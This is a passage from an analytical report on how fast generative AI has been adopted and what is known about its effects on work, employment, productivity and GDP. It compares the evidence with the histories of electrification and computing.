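| Personal computer | 19.7% in 1984 | 6.6 (from 1981) | 2.8 (from 1977) |
| Internet | 30.1% in 1998 | 10.0 (from 1995) | 4.3 (from 1991) |
| Generative AI | 54.6% in 2025 | 20 (from 2022) | 10.5 (from 2020) |

Generative AI keeps its lead in adoption if all three technologies are counted from an earlier start date. If only AI's date is moved back, to GPT-3's release in 2020, its pace is about the same as the internet's. ChatGPT's release is the fairer starting point for comparing mass products, because GPT-3 wasn't one. Using 2020 is defensible for dating the technology rather than the product, but the other two dates would then have to move back as well.

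Counts of individual products have the same weakness. ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users by the end of July 2026, three years and eight months after its release. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) says Facebook took six years to reach a billion, while The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* says eight and a half. The two articles probably count from different openings, since Facebook opened to Harvard students in February 2004 and to the general public in September 2006, and announced its billionth user in October 2012. Facebook's billion also included anyone who visited at least once a month, so ChatGPT's weekly count is a stricter test.

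People took up AI faster than the personal computer or the internet by any of these reasonable choices, but not only because AI is more useful. The IBM PC cost more than $1,500 in 1981, and early internet users needed a computer, a modem and a subscription. ChatGPT was free, and people could use it on devices they already owned, over networks that had taken decades to build.

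## Measuring effects on work, productivity and output

An adoption rate counts a worker who saves an hour a day with AI the same as one who uses it but saves no time. Economists therefore measure the effects of AI separately, and these usually look smaller as the unit of analysis gets larger. Gains on particular tasks exceed 10% in some experiments, while effects on national productivity are still hard to detect.

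### Experiments on tasks

The best-known study of AI in an ordinary workplace is of customer support agents. The literature review *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) reports that Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,179 agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies to customers. The employer gave agents the assistant in stages, so the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting for it.

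This method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose agents with the assistant go from 2.0 to 2.5 resolved issues an hour, while the others go from 2.0 to 2.2 over the same months. The estimated effect is $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$ issues an hour, because the second group shows how much agents would have improved anyway. The estimate is right only if both groups would have improved at the same pace without the assistant.

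*An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that the assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by about 14%. Newer and less skilled agents gained most, and the best agents gained little. One explanation is that the assistant spread the best agents' habits to everyone else. The 2023 survey also says customers were more satisfied. But *Generative AI in Action* (2026), which cites the study's 2025 version, reports little average change in satisfaction or in the share of problems resolved, so the gain was probably mostly in speed.

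A randomised trial with software developers found the opposite effect. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked 16 developers to list real jobs on software they helped maintain. The 246 jobs took two hours on average. For nearly all of them, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. The researchers, who worked at METR, defined the effect as

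$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1.$$

Jobs took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine-learning experts a cut of 38%. In the raw data the slowdown was 34%, but the jobs done with AI happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% figure adjusts for this.

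The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. They often knew things about the software that nobody had written down. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well, which fits the finding that it helped the best support agents least.

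Earlier studies of programming had found gains from AI, partly because of the tasks and measures they used. In one, AI cut the time to build a very basic web server by 56%, but that is a small, self-contained job much like examples in the training data. Others found increases of 14–51% in measures such as lines of code, which can rise without more work getting done. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by defining each job before randomly deciding whether AI could be used for it.

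METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

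Both later intervals include zero, so chance could explain the apparent speed-ups. The bigger problem is that some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and, according to METR (2026), between 30% and 50% of participants held back some jobs for the same reason. One said they avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. The true speed-up is therefore probably larger than the table shows, but the trial can't show by how much.

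Giving everyone the same task prevents participants' choice of jobs from skewing the results. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Since nobody had to work without AI, people had less reason to refuse to take part. However, the pilot compared only two models, so it didn't measure the benefit of AI as a whole.

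The customer support and programming figures also use different units. Resolving 14% more issues an hour means spending about 12% less time on each. Taking 19% longer on each job means finishing about 16% fewer jobs an hour. Anyone averaging results across studies should convert them to the same unit first.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Faster work doesn't necessarily change anyone's job or pay. A support centre whose agents resolve 14% more issues could take on more customers, hire fewer agents or shorten the queue. Economists use payroll and tax records to find out what employers do.

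Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, which handles payrolls for American employers. Their sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or help with. Exposure doesn't measure whether an employer uses AI.

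Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, employment in them would be at 110% of its starting level instead of 89%, so the shortfall is

$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 19\%.$$

The 19% is a gap between two groups, and nearly half of it comes from growth in the less exposed group. Older workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 6% overall, so the records show no widespread loss of jobs. The gap among young workers opened because firms hired fewer of them, not because more of them left or lost their jobs.

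The latest of the three published estimates of the gap (13%, 16% and 19%) was calculated differently from the others. The first two, including the 16% that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported that November, came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes affecting everyone at a firm. The 19% is a simple comparison without such adjustments. By that measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it has since widened by four percentage points rather than the six between the first and last published estimates.

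Allowing for education weakens the result considerably. Young workers' employment growth differed by 17.9 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. After the economists adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the difference was 9.1 points, with a standard error of 5.3, so chance could explain it. This adjustment may remove some of AI's effect along with the effects of other causes. Language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so AI may affect graduates' jobs because those jobs depend on education.

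Another reason for doubt is that exposed and less exposed occupations were already following different paths before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, so higher rates are an unlikely explanation. Young people's employment also fell mainly in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them rather than to help with their own work.

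Other studies of young Americans reach different conclusions. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees, and their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. But Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, find no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed.

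These results conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a job in a shop still counts as employed, despite earning less and not counting towards employment in an occupation exposed to AI. Fairlie and Wu also looked mainly at recent graduates as a whole, so the average would partly hide a loss among those with the most exposed degrees.

### The Danish evidence

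Danish data allow a more direct test because surveys of who uses AI can be linked to official records. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) combines monthly earnings and hours from those records with a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. The workers were in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, teaching and customer support. The study compares people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release.

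Earnings and hours changed by about the same amount in both groups. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, and the newer data haven't changed that finding.

Light use can't fully explain the result. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, paid for them and trained staff, 93% of workers had used them and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. Even daily users and people who reported large benefits showed no change in earnings or hours. Most users (85%) said they spent the saved time on other tasks. These self-reports may be unreliable, since developers in METR's first trial took longer with AI but believed it had saved them time.

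Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline among early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI in Denmark. But workplaces that encouraged chatbots had not cut back on young workers more than other workplaces. If AI were replacing junior staff, one would expect a larger decline at the workplaces that encouraged chatbots.

AI could still be responsible in ways this comparison would miss. A firm might stop hiring juniors because it expects to need fewer of them, before it uses AI much. Firms that use AI well might also take customers from firms that don't, so the job losses would appear at the firms without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise both kinds of problem. The Danish records also end in December 2024, 18 months before the American ones, and AI improved a great deal in between.

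Evidence from other countries is mixed too. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, cites studies that found less hiring of young, exposed workers in the United States and Britain. Norway had Europe's highest rate of generative AI use at work in 2025, but researchers there found only a slight, statistically insignificant decline among early-career workers (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026).

There is good evidence that young Americans in exposed occupations have fallen behind, but only weak evidence that AI is the main cause. Repeating the Danish comparison with records from 2025 and 2026 would probably help more than another study based on exposure.

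### One formula, very different forecasts

To go from tasks to the whole economy, forecasters often use a single multiplication:

$$\text{productivity gain} = \text{share of output affected} \times \text{average cost saving}.$$

If AI cuts costs by 20% in activities that make up 5% of output, the economy can produce the same amount with $0.05 \times 0.20 = 1\%$ fewer resources. This calculation follows from Hulten's theorem, which holds for small changes.

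Daron Acemoglu of MIT used it in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and that using it would be worthwhile for 23% of those within ten years, which gives 4.6% of the economy. For the saving, Acemoglu took 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of all costs, so the total saving on each affected task is about 14.4%. The forecast is then

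$$0.046 \times 0.144 \approx 0.66\%$$

over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

The 27% is the average of results from two experiments, the customer-support study (14%) and a study of professional writing tasks (40%). Using the customer-support figure alone would cut the forecast to about 0.34%, so the forecast for the whole American economy depends heavily on results from two small parts of it.

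In *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?*, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied the same formula with a wider range of inputs. Their estimates run from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. The last column below shows one set of round inputs that reproduces their median, though others would too.

| Input | Acemoglu | Inputs that reproduce Aghion and Bunel's median |
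|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those worth doing with AI within ten years | 23% | 50% |
| Labour cost saved on each | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| Gain per year, in percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 |

Each input in the last column is at most about three times Acemoglu's, but multiplying them makes the forecast ten times as large. Neither forecast is a measurement, and a reader who accepts the formula can still get almost any answer between the two by choosing different inputs.

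Acemoglu's first two inputs now look too low. The 23% came from research on computer vision, and AI has become much cheaper and more capable since. The 40% saving in the last column is harder to defend as an average, given METR's results with experienced developers. The formula leaves out new products and faster scientific research, which could matter more than cheaper versions of existing work. But it could also overstate the gains, because it assumes that people put the time they save to productive use.

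### Productivity in the national accounts

National statistics contain no separate entry for AI, as Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, point out, so economists have to look for its effects indirectly. One way is growth accounting, which splits growth in output into the parts due to labour, capital and everything else:

$$g_Y = \alpha g_K + (1-\alpha) g_L + g_{TFP}.$$

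Here $g_Y$, $g_K$ and $g_L$ are the growth rates of output, capital and hours worked, and $\alpha$ is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. Subtracting $g_L$ from both sides gives the growth of labour productivity:

$$g_Y - g_L = \alpha (g_K - g_L) + g_{TFP}.$$

Suppose labour productivity grows by 2%, capital per hour by 3%, and $\alpha$ is one third. Capital then accounts for one percentage point, and the other point is growth in total factor productivity (TFP).

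A new data centre counts as capital, so it can raise labour productivity without raising total factor productivity (TFP). Better ways of working with AI should raise TFP. But TFP is calculated as the output growth that measured inputs don't explain, so it also includes measurement errors and business cycle effects. For example, if a factory runs its machines harder during a boom, measured TFP can rise even though the technology hasn't improved.

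The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a measure of total factor productivity (TFP) that adjusts for how hard firms are using their workers and equipment. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that this measure grew by 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5%. That is a strong reason not to credit the whole 2.5% to AI, but weaker evidence that AI had no effect, because a single year's TFP figure is noisy and AI's gains could have offset a fall elsewhere.

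American productivity growth had picked up before most firms were using generative AI. It was 2.7% in 2024, compared with an average of 1–1.5% since the early 2000s, according to Marketplace (2025). Carollo and colleagues, in their review for the Federal Reserve, conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the pickup mostly had earlier causes. They did most of the analysis in June 2026, so it can't account for the latest models. They still expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually.

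Goldman Sachs similarly found gains of about 30% in two specific uses of AI, but no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found that measured gains were smaller than the executives perceived. The developers in METR's study had also overestimated AI's benefits.

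### Why imported chips cancel out

AI can also raise output before it makes anyone more productive, simply because companies spend money on it. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what a country produces, which statisticians calculate from spending:

$$GDP = C + I + G + X - M.$$

GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. If an American company buys $100 million of chips from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100 million. The two cancel out because the chips were made abroad. Imports don't reduce GDP, since subtracting them only removes foreign production that the investment figure had included.

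Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimated how much the data-centre boom had added to American GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumed that 75% of the extra spending went on imports, which leaves

$$1.3\% \times 0.25 \approx 0.3\%$$

of GDP in American production. Furman's own estimate is also about 0.3%, but it comes from a simulation with the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, which has 284 equations. In the model, the extra spending creates income that people spend again, while higher interest rates hold back other investment such as housing. These indirect effects seem to have roughly cancelled out.

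By the same multiplication, an import share of 60% would leave 0.5% of GDP and a share of 90% would leave 0.1%. Furman thinks the true share could be higher than 75%. But Furman also warns in *What If?* that the Federal Reserve's model tends to show small responses to any change, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

The stock market has probably had as large an effect on the economy as building data centres. Rising share prices make people feel richer and spend more. Furman estimates that the data centres and the stock-market boom together raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. If the boom ended, most of that gain could disappear. These figures exclude any productivity gains from using AI, for which Furman sees only small and debatable signs.

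Fortune (2025) reported a much larger figure that still circulates, Furman's calculation that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025. The figure counts imported equipment in full and covers all such investment, not just AI, so it doesn't mean that growth would have been close to zero without AI. Furman also said at the time that without the investment boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have led to more growth elsewhere, perhaps making up about half of the loss.

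### The productivity J-curve

One explanation for small effects so far is that firms are making investments the statistics don't count. A general-purpose technology such as electricity or the computer usually requires firms to train people and reorganise work before it raises productivity. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity first falls and then rises.

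A hypothetical firm's staff produce 100 units in 100 hours. In the first year of using AI, they spend 10 of those hours learning to use it and redesigning their work. They produce 90 units, so measured productivity falls by 10%, although the skills and methods they have developed are also valuable. In the second year they spend all 100 hours on production, and the new methods raise output to 105 units. Measured productivity rises by 17% from the first year, although the firm is only 5% more productive than when it started. Part of that 5% is a return on the 10 hours spent in the first year, which growth accounting would attribute to total factor productivity (TFP) because those hours were not counted as an investment.

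For a whole economy, the error in TFP growth is roughly

$$g_{TFP}^{\text{measured}} - g_{TFP}^{\text{true}} \approx s_K g_K^u - s_I g_I^u.$$

Here $g_I^u$ is the growth of uncounted investment and $s_I$ is its size relative to output. The uncounted capital it creates grows at $g_K^u$ and earns a share $s_K$ of income. Early on, investment grows quickly while the stock of capital is still small. If investment equals 2% of output and grows by 50% in a year, while the capital earns 1% of income and grows by 10%, measured TFP growth is too low by $1.0 - 0.1 = 0.9$ percentage points. Later, if investment stops growing while the capital earns 3% of income and still grows by 20%, measured TFP growth is 0.6 points too high.

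Humlum and Vestergaard see signs of the J-curve's early stage in Denmark, where employers have trained staff and set up AI tools, and workers have taken on new tasks such as checking AI output. Baily, Byrne and colleagues also note that economies have historically taken a long time to adopt revolutionary technologies. But measured gains would also be small if AI's benefits were small, so small gains alone aren't evidence for the J-curve.

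A proper test needs data on the uncounted investment. Firms that spend the most time on training and reorganisation should show the largest early dip in measured productivity and the largest rise afterwards. The Danish survey already records which workplaces invested in training and AI tools. The company accounts available to Humlum and Vestergaard ended in 2022, so the test has to wait for later accounts.

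National figures could also provide evidence against the theory. Measured TFP growth should rise once firms stop increasing their spending on training and reorganisation. If it does not rise within several years, the J-curve will have failed as an explanation for AI. Economists would need to set that period in advance. Otherwise, they could always say that the gains are still coming.

Brynjolfsson has bet the economist Robert Gordon $400 that American productivity will grow faster this decade than Gordon expects, according to Marketplace. The bet won't settle whether the J-curve is right, because productivity growth had already picked up for other reasons and Brynjolfsson could win even if AI contributed little.

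## When did broad impact begin?

Much of the dispute over when AI began to have broad impact is about where to set the threshold, and people who defend different dates often accept the same facts. Broad impact began in the 1980s if a company saving millions of dollars a year is enough, but it hasn't begun if using AI must have clearly raised national productivity. Setting the threshold at mass use or at measurable change in a single market gives dates between the 1980s and now.

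### Expert systems and cheque readers

Customers of Digital Equipment Corporation, a large American computer maker, chose from a wide range of components, and some orders included incompatible parts or left out essential ones. Technical editors checked the orders by hand, which caused a bottleneck, and many attempts to automate the job had failed. In 1980 John McDermott's team at Carnegie Mellon University delivered XCON, an expert system with about 750 rules for checking and completing orders. Polit writes in *R1 And Beyond*, an insider's account, that by the mid-1980s XCON had 2,500 rules and configured every VAX-11 computer the company made in the United States.

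In the late 1980s, Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported that XCON saved the company $25 million a year. XCON had processed about 80,000 orders by 1986, or roughly 13,000 a year, so the saving was perhaps $1,900 an order. Other companies then adopted expert systems. The Computer History Museum's *Expert Systems* (1985) counted several hundred in industry, and a few years later the chemical company Du Pont alone had 200 and expected to have 2,000 by 1990.

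These savings were large for one company but tiny for the economy. American GDP was about $4.9 trillion in 1987, so saving 1% of it would have taken nearly 2,000 systems as valuable as XCON, the industry's showpiece. Expert systems were also expensive to maintain. Digital's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain XCON, and Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of such a system. According to a 1999 history from the National Academies Press, many companies found expert systems "brittle", because a small change in knowledge or practice could make one obsolete. More than 12,000 were still in use in the late 1990s, but the North American market was worth only about $250 million.

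XCON followed rules that people had written, so its use doesn't show when neural networks began to have an impact. The best early evidence of that comes from banks. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) reported that their cheque reader, which used neural networks to recognise characters, was in commercial use and read several million cheques a day. Americans wrote roughly 50 billion cheques a year in the 1990s, so five million each working day would be about 2.5% of the total. If the often-quoted share of more than a tenth is right, it must refer to a later peak.

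The number of readings measures use, but the savings depend on how much each reading was worth. If each one saved a bank five cents of a clerk's time, five million readings a day would save about $60 million a year, more than twice XCON's figure. The five cents is only an illustration, but it shows that a narrow task can be worth a lot of money when people repeat it often enough. Few bank customers would have noticed any difference, though, which is a good reason not to call this broad impact.

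### Billions of phones

Schmidhuber (2019), in *Deep Learning*, dates broad impact to the 2010s, when large technology companies built neural networks into products that people already used. Google's speech recognition on Android phones improved greatly in 2015 after the company adopted a method based on the LSTM, a 1997 neural network design for processing sequences. Google and Facebook moved their translation services to LSTMs in 2016 and 2017. By 2017, Facebook was making more than 30 billion translations a week, and LSTMs helped suggest words on roughly a billion iPhones. Google also said in 2015 that a machine-learning system called RankBrain helped it order search results.

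Speech recognition reached a mass public only when it came with phones. Earlier, in 1997, Dragon Systems and IBM both released programs that could take dictation without pauses between words, but together they had sold just over 75,000 copies by the end of that year, according to the National Academies Press history.

The 2010s are therefore a much better date than 2022 for the start of mass use of neural networks. Schmidhuber has an interest in this date because his laboratory developed the LSTM, but the companies' deployments are not in serious doubt. A better objection is that counts of devices and translations measure reach rather than effect. The device counts include phone owners who never dictate anything, and Google already offered speech recognition and translation before it switched to neural networks. Measuring the effect would require knowing what people would have done with the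 older software.

One study comes close to answering this question for online shopping. In 2014 eBay replaced Bing's translator with its own machine-learning system for translating item titles, starting with English and Spanish. A panel of three experts accepted 90% of the new Spanish titles, up from 82%, so the share of unacceptable titles fell by almost half, according to MIT News' *When machine learning packs an economic punch*. In *Does machine translation affect international trade?*, Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu found that the change raised exports on the platform by 10.9%. These were exports from the United States to Spanish-speaking Latin America, according to NBER's *AI Improves Translation, Facilitates International Trade* (2018).

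Causal evidence like this is rare because companies usually improve their software gradually and for everyone at once, but eBay's switch had a clear date and affected only some pairs of countries. Trade also rose by 1.06% for each additional word in an item's title. This would be expected if better translation was the cause, because longer titles contain more words that could be mistranslated.

The result is strong for eBay but is limited evidence of wider economic impact. Some buyers may have moved their purchases from other websites, and higher exports don't necessarily mean higher productivity. The 2014 system also came before Google and Facebook switched to neural translation, so it may not have been a deep network. Erik Brynjolfsson himself warned against generalising, because eBay had to change little else to benefit, whereas most companies have to redesign their work first. NBER noted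 in 2018 that economists had found little evidence that AI had affected overall productivity, even though the error rate of the best speech recognition systems had fallen from 15% in 2011 to 5% in 2017.

### Chatbots, then data centres

The case for late 2022 depends on what people could do with the technology as well as how many used it. A translation network does one task where its owner chooses to deploy it, while a chatbot lets users choose the task, so one product could reach lawyers, programmers and schoolchildren in the same month. ChatGPT now has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and they know they are using AI, unlike most people who read translated posts in 2017.

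Employers have seen much less change. In early 2026, Yotzov and colleagues asked executives about the previous three years, nearly the whole period since ChatGPT's release. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year. That annual rate is about seven times Acemoglu's forecast and somewhat below Aghion and Bunel's median forecast.

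Surveys of executives don't measure what happened in schools or at home, and most messages to the consumer version of ChatGPT are unrelated to work. Late 2022 is therefore a good start date for broad social change but a weak one for economic change.

By 2025 and 2026, spending on AI was large enough to affect the wider economy. Carollo and colleagues found that investment in data centres had climbed sharply and pushed up the prices of inputs such as memory chips. Companies producing AI models had also become a noticeable part of the American software industry's output. Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has added about 0.3% to GDP.

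This spending would count towards output even if every data centre turned out to be useless. It is therefore reasonable to say that AI began to affect the national economy in 2025 and 2026, but not that it began to make people more productive then.

### The lesson of the electric motor

Economists on all sides of the debate use the history of electricity to explain why gains from AI might take time. Paul David made the comparison famous in a 1990 article about computers, and *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) summarises it. The light bulb dates from 1879 and the first central power stations in London and New York from about 1881. Yet in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, while steam engines, according to Devine (1983), still supplied about 80%. The electric share reached half around 1919 and about 78% in 1929,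 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor.

Productivity also rose late. David and Wright (1999) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few isolated inventions.

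Much of the delay came from existing factories, which were designed for steam or water power and used long shafts and belts to carry it to the machines. At first, many owners added electric motors to turn sections of the old shafts. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then build lighter, single-storey factories, place machines in the order of the work, and change one department without stopping the others. Scrapping a serviceable building to do this often didn't pay. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, found large gains among North Carolina factories that switched, and pointed to finance and infrastructure as reasons many others didn't.

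Like electric motors, AI seems to require firms to reorganise work, but old buildings don't slow its adoption in the same way. An office can start using a chatbot on the computers it already has, so adoption can be much faster than it was for motors.

The 1920s surge had a second cause, expensive labour, which has no obvious parallel today. Real hourly wages in American industry were 50–70% higher after 1920 than ten years earlier, partly because mass immigration from Europe had ended, so employers had to make better use of their workers. Britain also had electric motors and rising wages, but its annual growth in labour productivity rose by less than 2 percentage points, compared with about 3.6 in American manufacturing. David and Wright think differences in management and schooling help explain the gap.

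### Solow's remark

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the New York Times Book Review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (Stand-Up Economist, *Solow's computer age quote*). Consistent with his remark, American labour productivity grew 3.4% a year from 1948 to 1973 but 1.2% a year from 1979 to 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology.

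*The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) reviews one explanation, that computers weren't really everywhere. They made up a small share of GDP and of the country's capital. Figures in David and Wright fit this. Computers and other office machines provided at most 1.5% of the services American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, and 13.8% by 1990. Some benefits were also hard to count. For example, taking telephone bookings all night made an airline more useful to its customers but didn't raise its measured output.

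Growth in output per hour then rose to about 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Solow had described the data correctly, but anyone who concluded in 1987 that computers would never raise productivity was wrong within about ten years. The surge was short, so if AI closely followed the computer's history, it would bring a few years of faster growth and then another slowdown.

Pethokoukis applied Solow's line to AI in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. Messer (2026) used it again that October in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, arguing that the data won't show the boom until companies stop cutting costs and start building. Solow wrote about 17 years after the first microprocessor. If the count for AI starts with ChatGPT, AI has had less than four years to affect productivity, so the lack of a clear effect isn't much of a paradox.

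The trouble is that the count could start elsewhere. Electricity took about 35 years from the first factory motor in 1884 to the surge that began in 1919. Computers took about 25 from the microprocessor to the mid-1990s. Adding those lags to three possible starting points for neural networks gives these dates for a rise in productivity:

| Starting point | Computer's lag (25 years) | Electricity's lag (35 years) |
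|---|---|---|
| ZIP-code reader, 1989 | 2014 | 2024 |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 2037 | 2047 |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 2047 | 2057 |

Combining the two precedents with the three starting points gives dates that span 43 years, and the earliest has already passed without a clear surge. The precedents show that long delays are normal, but they can't date the gains from AI. David and Wright gave the same warning about computers, writing that history could justify saying it was too early to be disappointed, but not that a surge must eventually come.

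It is also unclear how far along AI is. About a quarter of American firms use it, which would put it between the factories of 1900 and 1919. But fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by most of the people who perform them, which looks more like 1900.

### Are the gains arriving?

Brynjolfsson is among the most prominent economists who think so. In February 2026 he wrote in the Financial Times that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, and that the economy was moving from investing in AI to benefiting from it. That growth fits the J-curve but doesn't by itself show that AI was responsible, and the Federal Reserve staff review attributes it mostly to earlier causes.

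Furman is also optimistic, though more about AI's future effect on productivity than its effect so far. He told 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), that American labour productivity had grown by an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, and that AI might have contributed about half a percentage point in total. That growth adds up to about 14% over six and a half years, so by his estimate AI's share would be less than a twentieth. His preferred forecast is that annual growth will rise from 1.5% to around 2.5%. After ten years, output per hour would be about 10% higher than if growth had stayed at 1.5%.

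Furman expects more because firms are at different stages. Most have hardly started using AI, some have become less productive while they work out how to use it, and perhaps 10% have already made large gains. These differences could easily cancel out in national figures. For example, there would be no net change if firms that produce 10% of output became 10% more productive while firms that produce 20% became 5% less productive. Furman is optimistic that the other firms will learn to do what the best ones do. That may be true, but the best 10% could also be firms whose work suits AI unusually well.

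Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told the same newspaper that there had been no "AI miracle". Mihov calculated that the growth in labour productivity in 2024 and 2025 did not come from total factor productivity (TFP), and that TFP had fallen in the 2026 data so far. Mihov also noted that hospitals want more radiologists than before, despite predictions that AI would make them useless. A fall in TFP over a few months is weak evidence about any technology, but it contradicts the claim that the gains are already visible.

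Mihov's and Furman's accounts of the past could both be right, because an effect of half a percentage point spread over more than six years is too small to find in national TFP figures. The two disagree mainly about whether larger gains will follow.

Carl Benedikt Frey doubts that AI will match even the computer's short surge. In Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, the argument rests on what Frey calls a verification tax:

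$$\text{net time saved} = \text{time saved on the draft} - \text{time spent checking it}.$$

Suppose a report takes an hour to write by hand and AI drafts it in five minutes. If checking the draft takes 15 minutes, the writer saves 40 minutes. If the writer has to redo all the reasoning, which takes an hour, the job takes five minutes longer than writing by hand. Frey argues that spreadsheets and search engines needed less checking, because a spreadsheet doesn't make up its results. In April 2026 the New York Times reported that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had filed a court motion with citations that AI had made up. The firm's own reviewers missed the errors, and the opposing lawyers found them.

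The verification tax explains why AI helped new support agents, whose answers were easy to judge, and slowed down experienced programmers in METR's first trial. It is less convincing as a permanent limit, because METR's later results point towards a speed-up and a computer can now check an AI's mathematical proof line by line. Most office work has no such checker, so the size of the tax will probably depend on how much of that work people can make easy to verify.

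Frey's statistics are also weaker than they look. He contrasts headline labour productivity growth of 1.8% (annualised, for the last quarter of 2025) with growth of 0.2% on an adjusted measure from the San Francisco Fed. The second figure appears to be for total factor productivity, which would normally grow more slowly than labour productivity, with or without AI.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a slow spread for a different reason. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products, and the changes people and organisations make to use them. Methods can advance quickly in the laboratory while the later steps take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators or professional rules limit what a machine may do. The LSTM, for example, took 18 years to get from a journal to Android's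 speech recognition. ChatGPT's growth counts against this view if spread means the number of users, but much less so if it means changes in how people work.

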